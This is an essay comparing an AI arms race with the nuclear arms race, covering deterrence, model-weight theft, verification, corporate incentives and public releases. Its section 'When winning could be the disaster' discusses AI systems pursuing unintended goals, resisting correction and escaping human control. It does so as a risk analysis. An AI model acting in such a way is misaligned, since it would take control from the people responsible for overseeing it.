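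More capable AI might remain useful indefinitely, since it could improve medicine, industry and weapons at the same time. If so, the leading country's advantage could keep growing. Fearon argues that this advantage would not let it dominate other countries, because nuclear weapons would still limit its power over them.

Fearon argues that nuclear weapons were revolutionary because they let a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade, even for the United States. A country that became enormously rich through AGI would face the same problem with any nuclear-armed rival. Fearon compares great-power conflict before 1945 to wrestling, in which the stronger side usually wins, and nuclear conflict to an auction, in which the two sides bid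 by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win the auction if it cares more about what is at stake.

To escape nuclear retaliation, the leader in AI would need either to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons in one attack or to build an almost perfect defence against them. The attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores, and hit them all at nearly the same time. Nobody could rehearse such an attack. An AI system could simulate it, but there would be no real attack to check the simulation against.

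Suppose, as an illustration, that an attacker must sink 12 submarines and has a 95% chance of success with each. If the attempts are independent, its chance of sinking all of them is:

0.95^12 ≈ 0.54

An attacker would need about a 99.6% chance of destroying each submarine to have a 95% chance of destroying them all. A single surviving submarine could destroy many cities.

Fearon thinks a perfect defence would be even harder to achieve. The rival could use missiles that change course unpredictably, add decoys, or smuggle bombs into the country as traffickers smuggle drugs. If AI somehow made it possible to find submarines anywhere in the oceans, the United States could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, and Russia could use Lake Baikal. A commander could make the choice of attack plan unpredictable by flipping a coin. Fearon concedes that he has no answer to a system that could control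 people's minds, though he doubts that nuclear weapons would be the main worry in that case.

Others are less confident that deterrence would survive. In the interview that Rodriguez introduced, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment discussed whether AI could locate all of a country's nuclear weapons at once, disable the networks that control them or greatly improve missile defence. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) argues that a large enough lead in AI would put deterrence at risk. It notes that military planners have long considered attacks meant to cripple an enemy's nuclear forces.

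The two sides might disagree about the submarine calculation's assumption that each search succeeds or fails independently. A new detection method might instead find all the submarines or none, and then the chance of success would depend mostly on whether the method worked. The attacker could also practise tracking submarines in peacetime, although it could not test the whole attack. Fearon reasonably answers that the other country would respond by hiding its weapons better, but he accepts that this response might take time and could be dangerous and expensive.

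Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, suggest that a frightened government might respond by letting more people order a launch, so that killing its leader would not prevent retaliation. It might also build a "dead hand", a system that fires its missiles automatically unless someone keeps cancelling the order. The Soviet Union had such a system, and Rendall and colleagues think automation might appeal to weaker countries that are losing ground. AI competition could therefore restart the nuclear arms race.

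The leader in an AI race would also have plenty to gain despite nuclear deterrence. Goldstein and Salib expect a country with AGI to win more proxy wars, because its rivals could not credibly threaten nuclear war over them. The loser could still defend its own territory.

If Fearon is right, being first to AGI is worth less than many people assume, so countries have less reason for a desperate rush to build it. They would have good reason to keep competing for wealth and influence long afterwards, which suggests the race would peak later. If AI could disarm a nuclear power, the race would peak earlier, because rivals would do almost anything to stop the leader from getting that far. Fearon's case seems stronger, at least for countries with large and well-hidden arsenals, but it is weaker while a country is still adapting its forces.

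### Copying and stealing

It took years to turn one working atomic bomb into a large arsenal. An AI model can be copied without that delay because its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned in training, are a computer file. Anyone who has the file and enough suitable chips can run many copies at once. Rendall and colleagues think AI systems could come to outnumber people.

Someone who steals an AI model's weights gets the finished product, whereas Klaus Fuchs could give the Soviet Union only a description of a bomb. Hatz reports that researchers who compare controls on AI chips with controls on uranium see no direct nuclear parallel to the release of a trained model.

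Chips are the main reason that stolen models might not spread so easily. They are physical objects, only a few companies can make the most advanced ones, and a thief with few chips could run only a few copies of a model. Several works in Hatz's review therefore propose that governments control chips as they control material for bombs. But chips give off no radiation and are harder to find. Controls would also do little against a rival that already had large data centres, and the governments most likely to steal a leading model probably have them.

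AI deployment should peak sooner after a breakthrough than nuclear deployment did, because AI models are easy to copy. The American government built most of its weapons plants after it had a working bomb, so its warhead production peaked 15 years later. AI companies have to build data centres before they can train a new model, and can then run it on the same chips, so its use could surge almost immediately.

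Theft's effect on how hard competitors try is less clear. Theft keeps a race close, and a close race usually encourages effort. In Hatz's summary of his argument, Ord expects that even security as good as that of Los Alamos would let key ideas out, leaving the leader very little time to work on safety. However, a company or government that expects to lose its lead to spies within months has less reason to pay for that lead. Followers might save their money and steal the result. Stalin did not save his money this way, but he could not have stolen a working arsenal.

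### Detecting and counting AI

Debris from the 1949 Soviet test left little doubt that the Soviet Union had a bomb. AGI has no equivalent test. Rendall and colleagues note that many people expect AGI within a decade, while a few say it already exists.

They also write that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles". Researchers test AI models in many ways, but the tests are imprecise and often fail to measure what they are meant to. Two governments could look at the same evidence and each conclude that it was ahead. In a crisis, both might then expect to win.

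Inspectors would also struggle to tell military AI from civilian AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. A missile silo has no civilian use, but armies and businesses can use identical AI systems. To learn what a data centre was doing, an inspector would have to look at a country's military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe therefore propose that leading governments and companies agree to make military AI easy to recognise, for example by running it on different hardware. They think companies might join for commercial reasons, such as keeping access to valuable markets.

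Miles Brundage, in the same collection, offers a more hopeful idea about verification, based on the fact that a chip can do only so many calculations per second. If inspectors knew where the advanced chips were, a country could account for how it had used most of them, and the unexplained remainder might be small enough to tolerate. Like the missile agreement of 1972, this approach concentrates on what outsiders can count. It has the same weakness, because two developers with equal numbers of chips may produce very different systems.

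Nuclear verification was not easy at first either. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 a single number summed up the gap between the United States and the Soviet Union on banning all nuclear tests. The treaty they signed that August did not ban underground tests. Panda (2026) concludes from this kind of history in *Trust, but P(verify)* that people should start the technical work on AI verification now, even if an agreement looks unlikely.

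Commercial competition reveals some of what a rival's AI can do. A foreign government can buy access to the leading American models and test them, whereas Stalin could not test an American bomb. But companies do not release everything they have, and a worried rival would most like to see the unreleased systems.

The lack of a clear threshold makes a single peak less likely, rather than shifting it earlier or later. After the Soviet test of 1949, American officials could hardly defend the existing programme. Governments watching AI may instead react to a series of ambiguous signs, sometimes too early and sometimes too late. Their position is closer to that of the CIA analysts who had to guess at Soviet missile numbers before there were reconnaissance satellites.

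### Companies, profits and public releases

In *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد* (2026), the Arabic version of a column for the *Financial Times*, the economic historian Adam Tooze argues that AI differs from the bomb mainly in its political economy. The Manhattan Project was a model of government-run science, whereas AI grew out of the search and online advertising business, and the executives in charge of it have large conflicts of interest. Technology companies first paid for AI with their own cash, then turned to Wall Street as the cost rose.

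Companies' financial stake in AI makes it harder to slow down and makes warnings harder to believe. In the newsletter *Against historic normalization*, Tooze (2026) repeats another commentator's remark that cancelling the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. Tooze also writes that when the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic spoke of existential risks and called for a slower pace, people immediately suspected them of wanting regulations that would protect their own companies. Oppenheimer's opponents questioned his judgement and later his loyalty, but he had no financial interest in the policies he recommended.

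The contrast is less sharp for the later nuclear race. Tooze himself notes that much American spending on nuclear weapons went to private contractors, who tried to keep Washington alarmed. Governments may also become more involved in AI. In 2024 a commission set up by Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and in February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, described the AI race as "Manhattan Project 2".

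Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, quotes Wright's phrase as an example of how common the comparison has become. She is partly interested in who makes the decisions. An American president can order a nuclear attack alone, and the head of a leading AI company can decide almost alone to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. The model would do so less directly, through users who used it for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Gibbons quotes a *Foreign Affairs* essay, according to which there is "no comparable analog" in the nuclear world to releasing such a capability to the public.

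Competitors can use, study and try to match a public AI model from the day it comes out. The nearest equivalent in the nuclear arms race was probably the Smyth Report of 1945, which gave a general account of the work on the bomb but did not give rivals a weapon to examine.

The profit motive makes spending come earlier in AI than it did in the nuclear arms race. Governments paid for nuclear weapons because they feared an enemy, so they spent the most after events such as the Soviet test and the Korean War. AI investors need only expect a profit, and they have not waited for agreement that AGI exists. They could also lose confidence and withdraw their money, in which case spending would peak before the first transformative AI for reasons that have little to do with any rival.

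Competition between companies is also a poor measure of competition between countries. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) describes the leading firms as fighting for market share in a nearly zero-sum game. It considers this description misleading for countries, since innovation in one country can help others grow. Governments might therefore start racing in earnest much later than companies did, or not at all.

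### When winning could be the disaster

A bomb may explode by accident, but it has no aims and will not try to avoid being dismantled. Developers train AI systems instead of specifying everything they do, so a trained system may pursue something its developers did not intend. People might not be able to correct a system far more capable than they are. Rendall and colleagues point out that this danger is new, whereas losing to a rival and going to war by accident are familiar from earlier arms races. A country could win the race and have its own AI system take control.

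Fearon's argument assumes that a government remains in charge of its AI systems, and he says he has no considered view on whether such systems could become a threat in their own right. The threat to destroy an enemy's cities deters its leaders because they care about their cities and their own survival. It is unclear what would deter an AI system that had escaped human control.

The physicists who asked whether a bomb might ignite the atmosphere also faced a danger that would have made victory meaningless, but they could settle the question fairly well by calculation. AI developers cannot similarly calculate how a much more capable system will behave.

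AI developers may get the chance to learn from smaller failures. Rendall and colleagues accept that superintelligence might develop slowly enough for societies to adapt. American engineers made warheads much safer by studying accidents that involved nothing worse than a crash or a fire. The same approach could work for AI if the early failures are small and developers have time to correct the causes, but a rapid intelligence explosion would leave them no time to do so.

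A shared danger could also give rivals a reason to stop together, since neither gains by being first to lose control, but people may not act on it. In *Why would anyone build it?*, Tallarita (2026) used Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb to examine why scientists kept working on something they thought might destroy humanity. He found their reasons eerily similar to those AI developers give today, and concluded that superintelligence will very probably be built if it is possible. His conclusion is supported by the fact that some scientists dropped their opposition to the hydrogen bomb once they had a good design. But those scientists did not think the bomb itself might turn on its makers, and AI developers who came to believe this about AI might behave differently.

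The difference that most changes the pattern is that the first success in the nuclear race was survivable, so the race could go on after 1945. Tooze notes that the first bombs could destroy particular cities, and that only the hydrogen bomb endangered civilisation as a whole. With AI, much of the risk might come with the first system that its developers cannot control. Risk would then peak earlier than in the nuclear case, and there might be no later race between countries.

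### Demonstrations and false beliefs

Parts of the nuclear precedent do not depend on how bombs work. Hiroshima showed Stalin that a bomb could be built and how much it mattered, and a demonstration of any technology does the same for rivals. AI developers demonstrate their technology whenever they release a better model, so their rivals will probably respond sooner and more often than nuclear rivals did. How the leader in a race will react is harder to predict from this history, because the United States relaxed after its success in 1945 but did not relax in 1961.

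Governments will also continue to act on what they believe about each other. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders think AI can do, rather than on what it can really do. Even if Fearon is right that no AI system could disarm a nuclear power, a government might attack first if it feared its rival was about to acquire one that could. Rendall and colleagues expect such fears to make countries quicker to use their weapons in a crisis, whether or not the fears are justified.

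The American government both overestimated and underestimated its nuclear rivals. Panda advises people working on AI agreements to avoid worst-case thinking. That advice would have helped in 1957, but in 1947 the CIA's worst case was much closer to the truth than its preferred estimate. Neither assuming the worst nor avoiding it is safe without better evidence, which is likely to be harder to get for AI. In 1961 a satellite could show that the Soviet Union had very few missile sites, whereas a photograph of a data centre shows roughly how large it is but very little about what the systems inside can do.
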